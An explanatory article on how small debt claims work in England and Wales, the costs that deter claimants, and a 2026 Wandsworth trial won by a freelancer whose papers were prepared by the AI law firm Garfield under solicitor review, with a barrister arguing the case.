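# Garfield AI's trial win and access to justice for low-value claims

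## How a small debt claim works in England and Wales, and why many are never brought

Garfield AI is a law firm in England whose software prepares small debt claims. It charges a few pounds for a letter and somewhat more for court documents. In 2026 a freelance consultant used it to win £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court, where a human barrister argued her case. Claims of that size go through the small claims track, the simplified county court procedure in England and Wales for most money claims up to £10,000. Many people use the track without a lawyer. Those who hire one normally pay the bill themselves even if they win, which explains much of the interest in cheaper ways to prepare a claim.

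### From unpaid invoice to hearing

Suppose a freelance designer finishes a job for a company, sends an invoice for £7,000 and hears nothing. She starts by sending reminders. She can also ask the Small Business Commissioner, a public official whose office will chase an overdue invoice for free (O'Sullivan, 2026, *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case*).

If that fails, she sends a letter before claim, a formal demand that sets out the contract, the sum and a deadline, and warns that she will sue. Fourteen days is a usual deadline for a simple debt between companies. An individual debtor, including a sole trader, gets 30 days under a separate protocol for debt claims, along with a standard information sheet and reply form. If she skips the letter, a judge can hold it against her later.

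This is also the time to consider whether the customer has any money. The law firm Cripps advises in its *Guide to dealing with a small claim* that suing someone who cannot pay wastes the court fees.

Next she issues the claim, online or on paper. She pays a fee and supplies the particulars of claim, a document that sets out the facts she relies on and the sum she is claiming. The customer has 14 days from receiving the particulars to respond. If it returns a form acknowledging the claim within that time, it has 28 days from receiving the particulars to file a defence. The customer can pay, admit some or all of the debt, file a defence, or bring a counterclaim, which is its own claim against her in the same case (for example, that her work was defective and cost money to put right).

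Defendants very often don't respond to the claim. Once the deadline has passed, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which the court gives without a hearing. County courts gave 368,000 judgments in April to June 2026, 94% of them by default, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). A default judgment is less secure than one a judge reached after hearing both sides, because the defendant can apply to have it set aside. The application costs £321, according to Shelter's *Court and tribunal fees*, and the defendant must usually show a real prospect of defending the claim.

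If the company files a defence, both sides complete a directions questionnaire, giving their views on the right track, their witnesses and the dates they cannot attend. Since May 2024 the court has sent most defended small money claims to compulsory mediation, a free telephone appointment of about an hour with a mediator from the court service. The mediator talks to each side separately and carries offers between them. Neither side has to settle, but the judge may penalise a party who fails to take part.

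Mediators held 10,001 sessions in July 2026 and settled 2,663 cases, or 26.6%, according to HM Courts and Tribunals Service's *HMCTS management information (accessible version)* (2026). In July 2025, they held 5,339 sessions and settled 29.7%. Mediation now settles many more cases than it did a year earlier, although about three in four mediated cases still end without a settlement.

For those cases the judge gives directions, which are instructions on how to prepare. The standard directions are in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the section of the Civil Procedure Rules that governs the track. At least 14 days before the hearing, each side must send the other and the court every document it relies on. The parties get at least 21 days' notice of the hearing date. In a dispute over unpaid work, the judge will usually want the written contract, the invoices and estimates, and a valuation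 of the work done. The judge may also order witness statements, which are signed accounts of what each witness knows, after considering the amount at stake and whether the parties have lawyers. The papers go into a trial bundle, the indexed file that the judge and both parties use at the hearing. If a party misses the 14-day deadline, the court may postpone the hearing and order that party to pay costs for the delay.

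The hearing is informal and normally takes place before a district judge, often in the judge's own room. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, and witnesses need not swear an oath. The judge can question everyone before the parties do, or limit the time for cross-examination. Most judges give their decision and brief reasons at the hearing. A claimant who does not attend and gives no warning may lose the claim. If the defendant does not attend, the judge can decide on the claimant's evidence alone. Either side can instead give seven days' written notice and ask for a decision in their absence.

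At present, a judge can decide a small claim without a hearing only if all parties agree. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC), which writes the rules, consulted in May 2026 on removing that requirement. Under the draft in the CPRC's *Part 27* (2026), a party could object up to seven days before the decision date, but the judge could go ahead anyway and would have to give reasons. The written documents would then matter even more, because judges would decide some claims on them alone.

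### Who does the work

English lawyers split this work between two professions. A solicitor advises the client, prepares the case and handles the correspondence and filings. A barrister specialises in arguing cases in court and usually takes instructions from a solicitor. A creditor who hires both gets a bill for each. In a debt claim, the solicitor works over several months on the letter, the particulars, the reply to any counterclaim, the questionnaire, the statements and the bundle, while the barrister reads the bundle and attends one hearing.

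She does not need a solicitor or a barrister. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*, which supplements the rules, allows a party to present their own case. Someone who runs their own case without a lawyer is called a litigant in person. A friend or adviser with no legal qualification may also speak for her, though usually only if she attends too. A company can send any officer or employee. She can also use a lawyer for only part of the case, either by writing everything herself and paying a barrister for the hearing, or by paying a solicitor to prepare the papers and speaking at the hearing herself. The Wandsworth claimant used software for the preparation and a barrister for the hearing.

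Bringing a small claim without a lawyer mostly takes time and confidence. Hearings are informal, but the claimant must first deal with forms, deadlines and documents. A designer who has never written particulars of claim, for example, has to work out what to include in them.

### What the court charges

The claimant pays the court an issue fee to start the claim and a hearing fee before the trial. The amounts are from HM Courts and Tribunals Service's *Civil court fees (EX50)*, and the totals are calculated from them.

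| Amount claimed, including interest | Issue fee | Hearing fee | Total | Total as a share of the largest claim in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £300 | £35 | £27 | £62 | 21% |
| £300.01 to £500 | £50 | £59 | £109 | 22% |
| £500.01 to £1,000 | £70 | £85 | £155 | 16% |
| £1,000.01 to £1,500 | £80 | £123 | £203 | 14% |
| £1,500.01 to £3,000 | £115 | £181 | £296 | 10% |
| £3,000.01 to £5,000 | £205 | £346 | £551 | 11% |
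| £5,000.01 to £10,000 | £455 | £346 | £801 | 8% |

For a £7,000 claim, the claimant pays £455 at the start and £346 before the hearing (reports of the Wandsworth case give the second fee as about £345). These fees come from a July 2025 list and still apply. The government raised many court fees on 13 July 2026, but neither of these is among the increases listed in the Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees*. The legal columnist Gold (2026) confirms in *Civil way* that the fees for starting money claims and for trials did not change.

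The issue fee rises sharply between bands. Issuing a claim for £5,000 costs £205, but issuing one for £5,001 costs £455. Because the bands include interest, a creditor with a £4,900 invoice can move into the higher band by adding the interest she is owed, and must then pay another £250 upfront.

If the claimant neither pays the hearing fee on time nor applies for help with it, the court automatically strikes out the claim, and she must pay to apply to have it reinstated. If the parties settle before the fee is due, she doesn't have to pay it, which gives her a reason to take mediation seriously. People who receive certain means-tested benefits, or who have low income and savings, can apply to have court fees reduced or waived. Shelter says people on universal credit must earn less than £6,000 a year to qualify.

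### What the winner gets back

In most larger civil cases in England and Wales the loser pays a good part of the winner's legal bill. Rule 27.14 of the Civil Procedure Rules switches that off for small claims. The judge may order one party to pay another's costs only if they fall under a short list of exceptions, and for an ordinary debt the useful ones are these:

- the court fees the winner has paid;
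- a fixed contribution towards a lawyer's charge for issuing the claim, in the order of £100 for a debt of several thousand pounds;
- reasonable travel and overnight expenses for attending the hearing;
- lost earnings from attending, up to £95 a day for each party or witness;
- an expert's fee, up to £750, if the judge allowed expert evidence at all.

The rules also allow up to £260 for legal advice, but only in claims for an injunction or an order to perform a contract, so someone chasing an invoice cannot claim it.

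Everything else a claimant spends on the case is an irrecoverable cost, which the loser does not have to repay even if the claimant wins. These costs include nearly all of a solicitor's time, the whole of a barrister's fee, and the evenings the designer spent on her own witness statement.

She can afford to sue only because of the same rule. If the company hires a City law firm and wins, she does not have to pay the firm's fees. She loses her court fees and whatever else she chose to spend on the case, and she may owe the other side's travel and a day or so of lost earnings. She can estimate her worst-case loss fairly closely before she starts, which is rare in litigation. This protection matters more to a freelancer than to a customer with a legal department.

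The protection also means that she pays her own lawyer even if she wins. If the lawyer charges £2,000, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, and the loser refunds the court fees, she keeps £5,000 of a £7,000 debt and £750 of a £2,750 debt. On a £1,500 debt, she ends up £500 worse off than if she had written the money off. The lawyer's bill depends mainly on the work involved, and a disputed £1,500 invoice can take as much work as a disputed £7,000 one.

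A Court of Appeal judgment of 31 July 2026 documents one example. Steven Orton sued Barclays for about £2,750 over undisclosed commission on an insurance policy. His solicitors offered to settle for £3,250, then lowered the figure in stages to £1,690. The bank offered nothing and repeatedly invited him to drop the case, which he did twelve days before trial. After reading the bank's evidence, he had concluded that he would need a barrister, whose fee he could not recover and would use up most of what he stood to win. All sides on the appeal accepted that his claim was arguable.

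Barclays then asked for its costs under the one open-ended exception in rule 27.14, which lets a judge award further costs against a party who "has behaved unreasonably". The district judge agreed that Orton had withdrawn too late and ordered him to pay £2,132.88 for costs the bank had incurred after 31 May 2024, a week before his withdrawal. A second judge upheld the order. For more than a year, Orton faced paying that sum for giving up a claim worth £2,750.

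The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), in *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, held that judges must start from the position that each side bears its own costs, and that whoever alleges unreasonable conduct must prove it. The test is whether the conduct "permits of a reasonable explanation". Suing with no prospect of success will usually fail this test. Withdrawing a claim, continuing and losing, or refusing an offer is not unreasonable in itself, although a judge may take a refusal into account. Cockerill reasoned that if the decision had stood, well-resourced parties could have used a string of letters and deadlines to escape the rule, and Orton would have been better off turning up alone and losing than withdrawing.

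This makes a small creditor safer, but it doesn't remove the reason Orton stopped, because the barrister's fee would still have been irrecoverable under the Court of Appeal's reading of the rule.

The protection also depends on the case staying on the small claims track. If a judge later moves it to a higher track, that track's costs rules apply as though the case had been there from the beginning. A large counterclaim can lead to this, so a creditor whose customer threatens a counterclaim has good reason to check how large it is.

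### Interest and compensation on late business debts

Small firms often forget to charge interest on late invoices. The Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998 lets a business that supplies goods or services to another business charge simple interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England base rate, starting the day after payment was due. If the contract sets no date, payment is normally due 30 days after the customer receives the invoice or the work, whichever comes later.

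The supplier can add fixed compensation to each late debt: £40 if the debt is below £1,000, £70 from £1,000 up to £9,999.99, and £100 from £10,000. If chasing the debt reasonably cost more than that, the Act allows a claim for the difference. A creditor would be unwise to rely on this to recover a lawyer's bill for the lawsuit itself, because rule 27.14 limits recoverable costs to a closed list, and a judge may well refuse to allow the same bill as compensation.

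The designer qualifies because she and her customer both dealt in the course of business. If she had designed a wedding invitation for a private customer, the Act would not apply. She could still ask the court for interest under its general power, and claimants commonly ask for 8% a year. The statutory rate also does not apply if the contract has its own substantial remedy for late payment.

If the base rate is 4%, for example, the statutory interest rate is 12%, and a £7,000 invoice that is a year overdue earns £840 in interest. The £70 compensation brings the total to £910, slightly more than the two court fees combined. The claimant has to ask for this money in the particulars of claim and then collect it, but it is added to the debt and can offset part of the costs she cannot recover under rule 27.14.

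### How long it takes

She will wait most of a year for a trial. For small claims that reached trial in April to June 2026, the median time from issue to trial was 41 weeks. Legal Futures puts the mean at 48.5 weeks, which is higher because a minority of cases take much longer. The courts' own monthly series, which also uses the mean, was at 47.4 weeks in July 2026.

The median shows no clear trend. In the last quarter of 2025 it was 6.4 weeks shorter than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly October to December 2025*. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.7 weeks longer than a year earlier. The mean is still about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

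This does not include the weeks of reminders before the claim is issued, or the time it takes to collect from a defendant who loses and still won't pay. Waiting a year for £7,000 also costs a freelancer with rent due money, and 12% interest on the debt may not cover that cost if she has had to borrow on a credit card.

### The debts that never reach a court

In his 2026 speech *AI and Civil Justice*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Briggs recalled that the main weakness he had identified in a 2016 review of the civil courts was very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims. He blamed the disproportionate cost of lawyers and the risk of having to pay the opponent's legal costs. On the small claims track, rule 27.14 removes most of that risk, but it worsens the problem of lawyers' cost because a winner cannot recover it from the loser.

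It is much harder to establish how many creditors give up for that reason. The courts received 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the current series began in 2009, and 245,000 of those were for less than £500. But the Ministry of Justice thinks the rise probably came from companies pursuing drivers over parking on private land. Firms that issue thousands of claims can spread the cost of preparing them, unlike a designer with one customer who won't pay. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims in the same quarter and that 12,000 claims went to trial. Those totals cover every track, and the trials mostly belong to claims from earlier quarters, but plainly only a small share of claims reach a contested trial.

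Court statistics begin when somebody issues a claim. Nobody files a form on deciding not to sue.

Press coverage tends to cite a very large number instead. O'Sullivan, for example, puts the late payments owed to small and medium-sized firms at £70.4bn and says about 85% of freelancers have had a late or missed payment. The article gives no survey, year or sample for either figure. It is also unclear whether the £70.4bn is the amount overdue on a given day or the total that went overdue in a year.

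The £70.4bn total should be read with some caution. The UK has around five and a half million small and medium-sized businesses, and about three-quarters of them employ nobody. Spread evenly, the total would be nearly £13,000 for each business, including every part-time sole trader. If it is right, a large part of it must be on bigger firms' invoices for well over £10,000, the limit of the small claims track. The 85% figure has a different problem, because it counts a freelancer who was once paid a week late together with one who was never paid.

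Only some late payments matter for access to justice. Most late invoices get paid in the end, some debtors have no money, and some have a fair complaint about the work. The debts that matter are valid, owed by someone who could pay, and abandoned because pursuing them costs too much. To count them, a researcher would have to ask a representative sample of small firms about particular unpaid invoices, including how large they were, whether the firm considered a claim and why it stopped. Neither of the figures in circulation comes from anything close to such a survey. The argument that there are many such debts relies on the arithmetic of rule 27.14 and on decisions like Orton's, which are decent evidence that the problem exists but very little evidence of its size.

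## The £7,000 claim at Wandsworth County Court

Tamires Camal Taquidir is a freelance human resources (HR) consultant who works with hospitality businesses. Her claim against one of them is among the small share that reach a contested trial. The main question at trial was what two people had agreed in a bar.

### From an oral agreement to a judgment

The conversation took place in a bar in Kensington, west London, some years before the trial, according to One Essex Court, the chambers of the barrister who argued her case. The fullest account of what came next is *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a feature in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) based on interviews with Taquidir, her barrister and Garfield's founders. Taquidir told the magazine that she had worked under the name of a friend's business and that they put nothing in writing because they trusted each other. When the arrangement ended, the friend refused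 to pay her for the last two months. Feeling taken advantage of bothered her more than the money did, and she suspected he was counting on her not to pursue it.

A lawyer friend warned her that the usual route through solicitors would be expensive, and suggested Garfield AI. She first logged on in July 2025. She answered the software's questions about which invoices she wanted to chase, what the two sides had agreed, and which parts of the agreement were only spoken and which she could support with emails. She paid nothing at this stage. She said she never felt embarrassed about asking the same question twice.

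Taquidir's demands for payment failed, and she filed the claim in November 2025. The business hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. In Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, she says the counterclaim "was intended to intimidate me". The public accounts do not explain what it was for, but it was probably not very large, since a large one could have moved the case off the small claims track.

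The trial took place on 14 May 2026, between 24 and 28 weeks after Taquidir filed. The median for small claims tried that quarter was 41 weeks. The trial lasted three hours, and both sides had barristers. Seven witnesses took part, according to a Telegraph report summarised in SUD.UA's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time*. The judge reserved judgment, meaning she gave her decision after the hearing. She found for Taquidir, awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

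### Conflicting dates and sums

Garfield announced the win on Monday 22 June 2026, and Vioque (2026) reported the announcement that day in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*. Some outlets confused the date of the announcement with the date of the case. HRD's *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* gives 22 June as the date of the judgment. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, refers both to a win "last month" and to a trial on 22 June.

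Sources also disagree about the month of the judgment. The Financial Times put it in May, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, while the Law Society Gazette put the award in June. The judge reserved her decision, so it must have come after the trial on 14 May and no later than the announcement on 22 June. The Financial Times may have given the month of the trial instead, but the judgment could also have come in late May.

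China Newsweek reports that the business withheld £5,000 for the last two months, but the British coverage consistently gives the debt as £7,000. Interest and court fees could account for most of the gap. Her barrister mentioned a debt 18 months overdue when he explained the interest to the magazine. Over 18 months, £5,000 earns £900 at an annual rate of 12%. Adding £70 in fixed compensation and £801 in court fees brings the total to £6,771, close to the "approximately £7,000" in Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*.

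That is only a guess. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes the whole £7,000 as unpaid fees, so the magazine may have the wrong figure, or the £5,000 may have been only part of the debt. The £455 issue fee she paid doesn't show which is right, because it applies to every claim above £5,000 and up to £10,000.

### Who did what

The table combines the accounts in Legal Futures and China Newsweek.

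| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Supplying the facts, messages, bank statements and invoices | Taquidir |
| Letter before claim and particulars of claim | Garfield's software |
| Response to the defence and counterclaim | Garfield's software |
| Directions questionnaire | Garfield's software |
| Four witness statements | Garfield's software |
| Trial bundle | Garfield's software, with evidence Taquidir gathered |
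| Finding possible barristers | Philip Young, Garfield's founder |
| Choosing the barrister | Taquidir |
| Cross-examination and closing argument | Dominic Li, barrister |

Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 for its work, not including the barrister's fee. Some of the coverage left out the human work in preparing the case. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first*, for example, says she won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work", but Young, a solicitor, told China Newsweek that he personally reviews every document the software generates.

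Taquidir's own work is also easy to overlook. The software's only information about the conversation in Kensington came from her and her witnesses. It could organise their recollections into statements, but people still had to remember the events, find the messages and check that the statements were true.

She could have presented the case herself but decided against it, partly because English is not her first language. Young asked the clerks who manage the barristers' work at One Essex Court for the names of junior barristers. He knew the clerks from his years as a litigator in the City of London. Taquidir picked Li from their list, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial.

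Li qualified in 2024 and was in his first year as a full member of the chambers. He told China Newsweek that his usual cases are worth £50 million or more and last for years, and that junior barristers seldom get to speak in them. He takes on small claims because he can run them himself. He spent two days preparing for this one.

Garfield emailed him a PDF bundle of 150 to 200 pages. He found it more professional than he had expected and singled out the witness statements for their detail. A lawyer preparing such statements would normally talk to each witness several times and then write up the notes.

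The one mistake Li found was in the software's interest calculation. He emailed Garfield to have it corrected, which he likened to getting ChatGPT to fix its own error. He did not say how large the mistake was. On a £7,000 debt at 12% a year, a start date wrong by a month would change the total by £70, so an error of this kind would be unlikely to lose anyone a case. But it reached the barrister, and a claimant who went to the hearing alone would have had to notice it herself or rely on the judge or her opponent to do so.

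### Proving what two people agreed

An oral contract is generally as binding in English law as a written one, but it is harder to prove because the judge has no signed document to read the terms from. The claimant has to show that the agreement more likely than not existed and had the terms she alleges. In this case, the parties disagreed about whether there was an agreement and, if so, what its terms were.

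With no document recording the deal, a judge has to infer what was agreed from what people did afterwards. The judge looks at whether the consultant sent invoices, whether the customer objected to them at the time, whether the customer paid for earlier months, and whether their messages make sense only if one of them was paying for the work. The judge then hears the witnesses and decides whose account fits those records better. Such a case can be difficult even when there is very little argument about law, because an honest witness may misremember a conversation from years ago.

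Taquidir brought about 150 pages of evidence, including WhatsApp messages, bank statements and invoices, covering everything from her first chat with the other side to the email in which they fell out. The software had advised her to set out the whole course of events because the judge would look at the evidence only on the day of the trial. By her account, the defendant submitted five pages, and she worried that he might be holding back something decisive. But the two sides have to exchange documents in advance, so he would have had trouble producing a surprise document at the trial.

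The number of pages is a poor measure of the strength of a case. In a three-hour hearing with seven witnesses, a judge has little time to read many chat messages and can miss the important ones. Taquidir also needed more pages than her opponent because she had to prove the agreement, while he could simply deny it. But he had to prove his counterclaim, and five pages seems short for that.

A continuous record is particularly useful in a dispute like this one. If the business withheld only the last two months' pay, as she told the magazine, it had presumably paid her for earlier months, and her bank statements would show this. A defendant who said she had agreed to work for nothing would need to explain those payments.

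By the end, the defendant's position appears to have been that Taquidir had agreed to do the work for free. Li recalled that, at a key moment in the cross-examination, the judge asked the defendant whether this was what he was saying, and he said yes. Li said the question would look like a routine check of the defendant's case on a transcript, but in the room he could tell from the judge's tone and pauses that she doubted the answer.

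Li thinks picking up such signals is a large part of advocacy. A barrister who hears doubt in a judge's voice can put the argument another way, and one who sees that a witness is nervous can change the next question. He thinks AI can handle the predictable and repeatable parts of legal work but cannot yet read a courtroom and respond to it. He is describing the value of his own profession, and his view of what the software can't do may soon be out of date. But cross-examination depends on answers that nobody has heard before the hearing, and a closing argument has to deal with testimony given minutes earlier, so a bundle prepared in advance can't contain those answers or that testimony.

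### How much the software and the barrister each contributed

Young's public statements about the win differ in how much of it they attribute to AI. In the announcement, he said that "AI did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system" and credited the software with making it affordable to get to a hearing. On LinkedIn, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, he wrote that "an AI lawyer" had won a trial against human opposition.

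He offers two main pieces of evidence for the software's contribution. One is that its papers attracted no criticism. He told Legal Futures that Garfield's name was "all over the court papers", that the other side's lawyers and the judge had scrutinised them, and that the judge made no comment about the AI. This is mild evidence in his favour, because a judge deciding a small claim has no particular reason to praise the paperwork but might well have mentioned a serious defect. The law firm Slaughter and May contrasts the Wandsworth case with one in which another firm, Pinsent Masons, misled the High Court by relying on search results from an AI system. Taquidir's case gave the software less opportunity to make that kind of mistake, because it depended on facts and gave a drafter little reason to cite earlier judgments.

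Young also argues that the case would not have existed without Garfield, because Taquidir could not afford lawyers. Taquidir did eventually pay for a barrister, so the obstacle was the cost of having a solicitor prepare everything over many months. She could also have written the documents herself or tried a general chatbot. Still, she says that Garfield enabled her to "pursue the claim and keep going", and she is in the best position to know. Her statement is better evidence of the software's value than the verdict, because it concerns whether she would have reached court without it.

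Readers of Legal Cheek were less impressed. One commented that "an AI drafted some documents and a barrister won the case". Another asked whether a barrister had merely won "a simple debt collection matter", and a third credited Li's academic record and leading chambers. These are anonymous comments under a news story, but Li's account supports part of the objection. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026), he wrote that the software's documents gave him "a solid foundation" for his cross-examination and closing, but that "this was not a case that could be won on paper".

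The word "simple" is less fair, because it probably describes the law but not the facts. Young points out that the trial had numerous witnesses, extensive cross-examination and a reserved judgment, whereas an ordinary small claim might take an hour and end with a decision on the spot. The reserved judgment suggests that the judge wanted time to think, although she may just have run out of time that day.

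Separating the software's contribution from Li's would require seeing the same trial with Taquidir speaking for herself, and again with Li working from papers prepared without the software. Li's best anecdote doesn't clearly favour either, because the judge asked the telling question and might have asked it even if Taquidir had no barrister. The contrast between 150 pages and five is just as hard to interpret, since the software may have prepared a better file than the defendant's solicitors did, or their client may have had little to give them. Taquidir may also have won mainly because she was telling the truth and had kept her messages.

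The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the software produced papers good enough for a barrister to use in a contested trial against professional opponents. Li called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". Mark Lewis, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood, went further and told Computer Weekly that the result validates Garfield and its platform, but that is a lot to conclude from one trial. According to China Newsweek, this was the only one of roughly 700 claims handled through the platform to reach trial. So Garfield did not pick its best result from several, but nobody can yet estimate how often its papers would be good enough at trial.

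The court has not published the judge's reasons, which is normal for a small claim. Without them, outsiders cannot check which evidence persuaded her, how she calculated the award, why the counterclaim failed or whether she criticised any of the documents. Only Young has reported that she said nothing about the AI. Most of the detail in the coverage comes from the winning side (Garfield, its client, her barrister and his chambers), and the defendant's version is largely missing. Slaughter and May found no public indication that the defendant intended to appeal. The decision does not bind other judges, so it matters as an example.

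### Whether it was a world first

Garfield announced that nobody in the world had previously won a court trial "with the support of a regulated AI lawyer". The Law Gazette noted that some people questioned this. Whether Garfield's statement is true depends heavily on its qualifying words.

The claim that this win was a national first depends mostly on the word "regulated". The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorises and disciplines law firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield in May 2025 and described it as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. More than a year later, Owens reported that it was still the only one, so the first trial it won was bound to be the first for any such firm in the country.

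Without that word, the claim fails. NBC News' *These people ditched lawyers for ChatGPT in court* describes an American tenant named White who used ChatGPT and another AI service, Perplexity, to fight her eviction. Before Garfield's trial, she overturned the eviction notice on appeal and avoided about $55,000 in penalties. She won an appeal rather than a trial, but she used AI throughout and had no lawyer to argue for her, so AI arguably played a larger part in her win than in Taquidir's.

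"AI law firm" would be a fair description of Garfield, but "AI lawyer" is inaccurate. The regulator authorised a company, and no AI system holds a lawyer's qualification. When a Law Gazette columnist questioned Garfield's chatbot, it replied, "I am not a lawyer. I am an AI legal assistant".

"With the support of" is accurate, but Young left it out on LinkedIn, where he claimed "the first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition, anywhere, ever". That claim is wrong because Li, who is human, argued the case. Garfield did not attempt anything at Wandsworth like the 2023 plan by DoNotPay, an American company, to have a chatbot fight a client's speeding ticket in a courtroom. DoNotPay dropped the plan after its chief executive said that state bar prosecutors had threatened him with jail (Hearing, 2023, *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense*).

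The claim to be first "anywhere in the world" is hard to verify, because nobody keeps a global register of trials in which AI prepared the papers. But any competing case would need another regulated AI law firm. Owens found no equivalent licensed in Canada, HRD says the United States has approved none, and a Chinese law professor told China Newsweek that her country's rules would not currently allow a technology company to set one up. The claim is therefore plausible in its narrow form. One Essex Court words it most carefully, calling Garfield a law firm, not a lawyer, and saying only that the case is "understood to be" the first of its kind.

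## How the software prepares a claim

Garfield grew out of unpaid invoices owed to Philip Young's brother-in-law Andy, a plumber who worked near Sheffield. Some of Andy's customers could pay him but assumed he was too busy to chase them. Young, then a commercial litigator in the City of London, used to help Andy through the small claims process, which Young thought was more complicated than it was meant to be. In The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he says £2,000 or £3,000 meant a summer holiday to Andy.

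Young left his firm in 2022 and was on a road trip across the United States when OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in spring 2023, and he decided to build something for people like Andy. He recruited Daniel Long, a physicist who was about to start a doctorate in Australia on computing with light, and showed him a flowchart of every route a small debt claim can take. They spent about two years turning the flowchart into software. Their firm had five employees when the SRA authorised it, according to the Law Gazette.

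### Two kinds of software

Garfield's software has two parts. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to read and write documents, extracts facts such as dates, names and sums from what the claimant uploads or types. An expert system, which applies fixed rules that people wrote, uses those facts to work out whether the claim is valid, what the claimant can do next, when each deadline falls and which document the court requires.

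In Litigating AI's *Daniel Long*, an episode of a podcast that Young hosts, Long gives accuracy as the main reason for this split. Invoices come in too many layouts for anyone to write a rule for each one, so a language model is well suited to reading them. For deadlines, the court has already written the rule, and the same dates must always give the same answer. If a claim needed 20 such decisions and a model got each one right 99% of the time, it would get all 20 right in only about 82% of claims. Ordinary code gets them right every time, provided the programmer understood the rule. Long also thinks that running fixed rules through a language model would waste computing power even if models became reliable enough.

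The expert system controls what the language model can do. Long first built it as one enormous chain of if-then conditions, then replaced that with separate modules for the stages of a claim. Each module lists the actions a claimant can take at that stage and the documents the software can produce. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Garfield Law*, he says that when a claimant types a message, several language models run in parallel, each working out how the message changes a different part of the claim. The software shows the claimant the facts it has recorded so that she can correct them, and ordinary code tests whether the claim still meets the rules. No document goes out until she has approved it and Young has reviewed it. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* (2025) called this process "a guided workflow with checkpoints and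 human oversight".

The design is most vulnerable where the rules rely on details the model extracted. The software applies the rules as if those details were correct, so a wrong date produces a wrong deadline.

The founders are also vague about which part of the software writes the prose. Long says the AI extracts information and the expert system generates the documents, which makes sense for a court form or a standard letter. But a template can't produce a witness's account of a conversation in a bar, so a language model presumably writes much of the longer documents.

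Long says the team has spent more time testing the product than building it. In one kind of test, a language model plays a claimant, sometimes one with no valid debt, and the team checks whether the software classifies the claim correctly. This is an easy way to find a broken branch in a complicated flowchart. But real claimants forget part-payments and upload the wrong version of a contract, and simulated ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

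### Intake: reading one invoice

A claimant starts by uploading invoices and any written contract, then answers questions about what the documents leave out. An invented example shows how the software would divide the work.

On 3 February 2026 a freelance designer invoices a café company for £4,800: £1,500 for menus, £1,900 for signs and £1,400 for extra website pages. The company has paid a £600 deposit, so it owes her £4,200. The invoice is payable within 30 days. Her one-page contract covers the menus and signs, has no term on interest and requires changes to be in writing. The company agreed to the website pages over the phone. She issues her claim on 1 September 2026. This example assumes a Bank of England base rate of 4%.

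| Facts the model must extract | Results that follow by rule |
|---|---|
| Invoice date of 3 February 2026, with 30 days to pay | Payment due on 5 March; interest runs from 6 March |
| Balance of £4,200 after the deposit | Below the £10,000 limit; £70 fixed compensation |
| Business customer, and no interest clause in the contract | Statutory interest at 12% a year |
| Customer is a limited company | 14 days to answer the letter before claim, where a sole trader would get 30 |
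| Ordinary contract, not a deed | Six years to sue, where a deed would allow 12 |
| No arbitration clause | The claim can go to court |

Counting both 6 March and 1 September, the debt has earned 180 days of interest:

£4,200 × 12% × 180 ÷ 365 = £248.55

Adding the £70 compensation brings the claim to £4,518.55, and the issue fee is £205. The interest grows by £1.38 a day.

This is easy arithmetic for a program, but it depends on a correct reading of the invoice. If the model took the £4,800 total and missed the deposit, the claim would come to £5,154.05, which is £635.50 too much. Because the claim would exceed £5,000, the designer would also pay £250 more to issue it. If the invoice gave the date as 03/02/2026 and the model read it in the American order, as 2 March, she would lose 27 days of interest, or about £37.

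The programmed rules can be wrong too. Statutory interest uses the base rate in force on the last 30 June or 31 December before interest began to run, and the rate then stays fixed for that debt. If a programmer used the current base rate instead, the software would miscalculate the interest on many debts until somebody noticed.

Taquidir's barrister, Dominic Li, found an error in the interest calculation. The error was small, but the expert system is supposed to get this kind of sum right every time. The public accounts don't explain whether it came from a misread date, which would affect one claim, or a badly written rule, which could affect hundreds.

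The Lawyer Portal (2026), a careers site for law students, attributes the difference between the £5,000 and £7,000 reported for her debt to interest alone. But at 12% simple interest, a £5,000 debt takes three years and four months to accrue £2,000, more than twice the 18 months that Li mentioned.

Claimants can avoid some reading errors by connecting their accounts. According to Garfield's (2026) listing in the app store for Xero, an accounting service, the link supplies invoice amounts, due dates, outstanding balances and customers' contact details. A finance team can also select many invoices at once and start a claim on each. If the designer had recorded the deposit in Xero, the £4,200 balance would arrive as a number in a labelled field, so no model would have to find it in a PDF. But the accounts would not record the phone call about the website pages, so she would still have to explain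 that herself.

For a corporate debtor, the software also searches Companies House, the public register of companies, and assesses whether the company looks solvent. This can save a claimant from paying court fees to sue a company that can't pay. But private companies normally have nine months after their financial year ends to file accounts, so the latest accounts can be up to 21 months old, and a business such as a café chain can run out of money much faster than that.

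### The reminder and the letter before claim

Once the facts are in place, the claimant chooses between a polite reminder and a letter before claim. The reminder needs little more than the invoice details. The letter must also show how she calculated the sum and include copies of the key documents, according to Which?'s *Letter before making a small claims court claim*.

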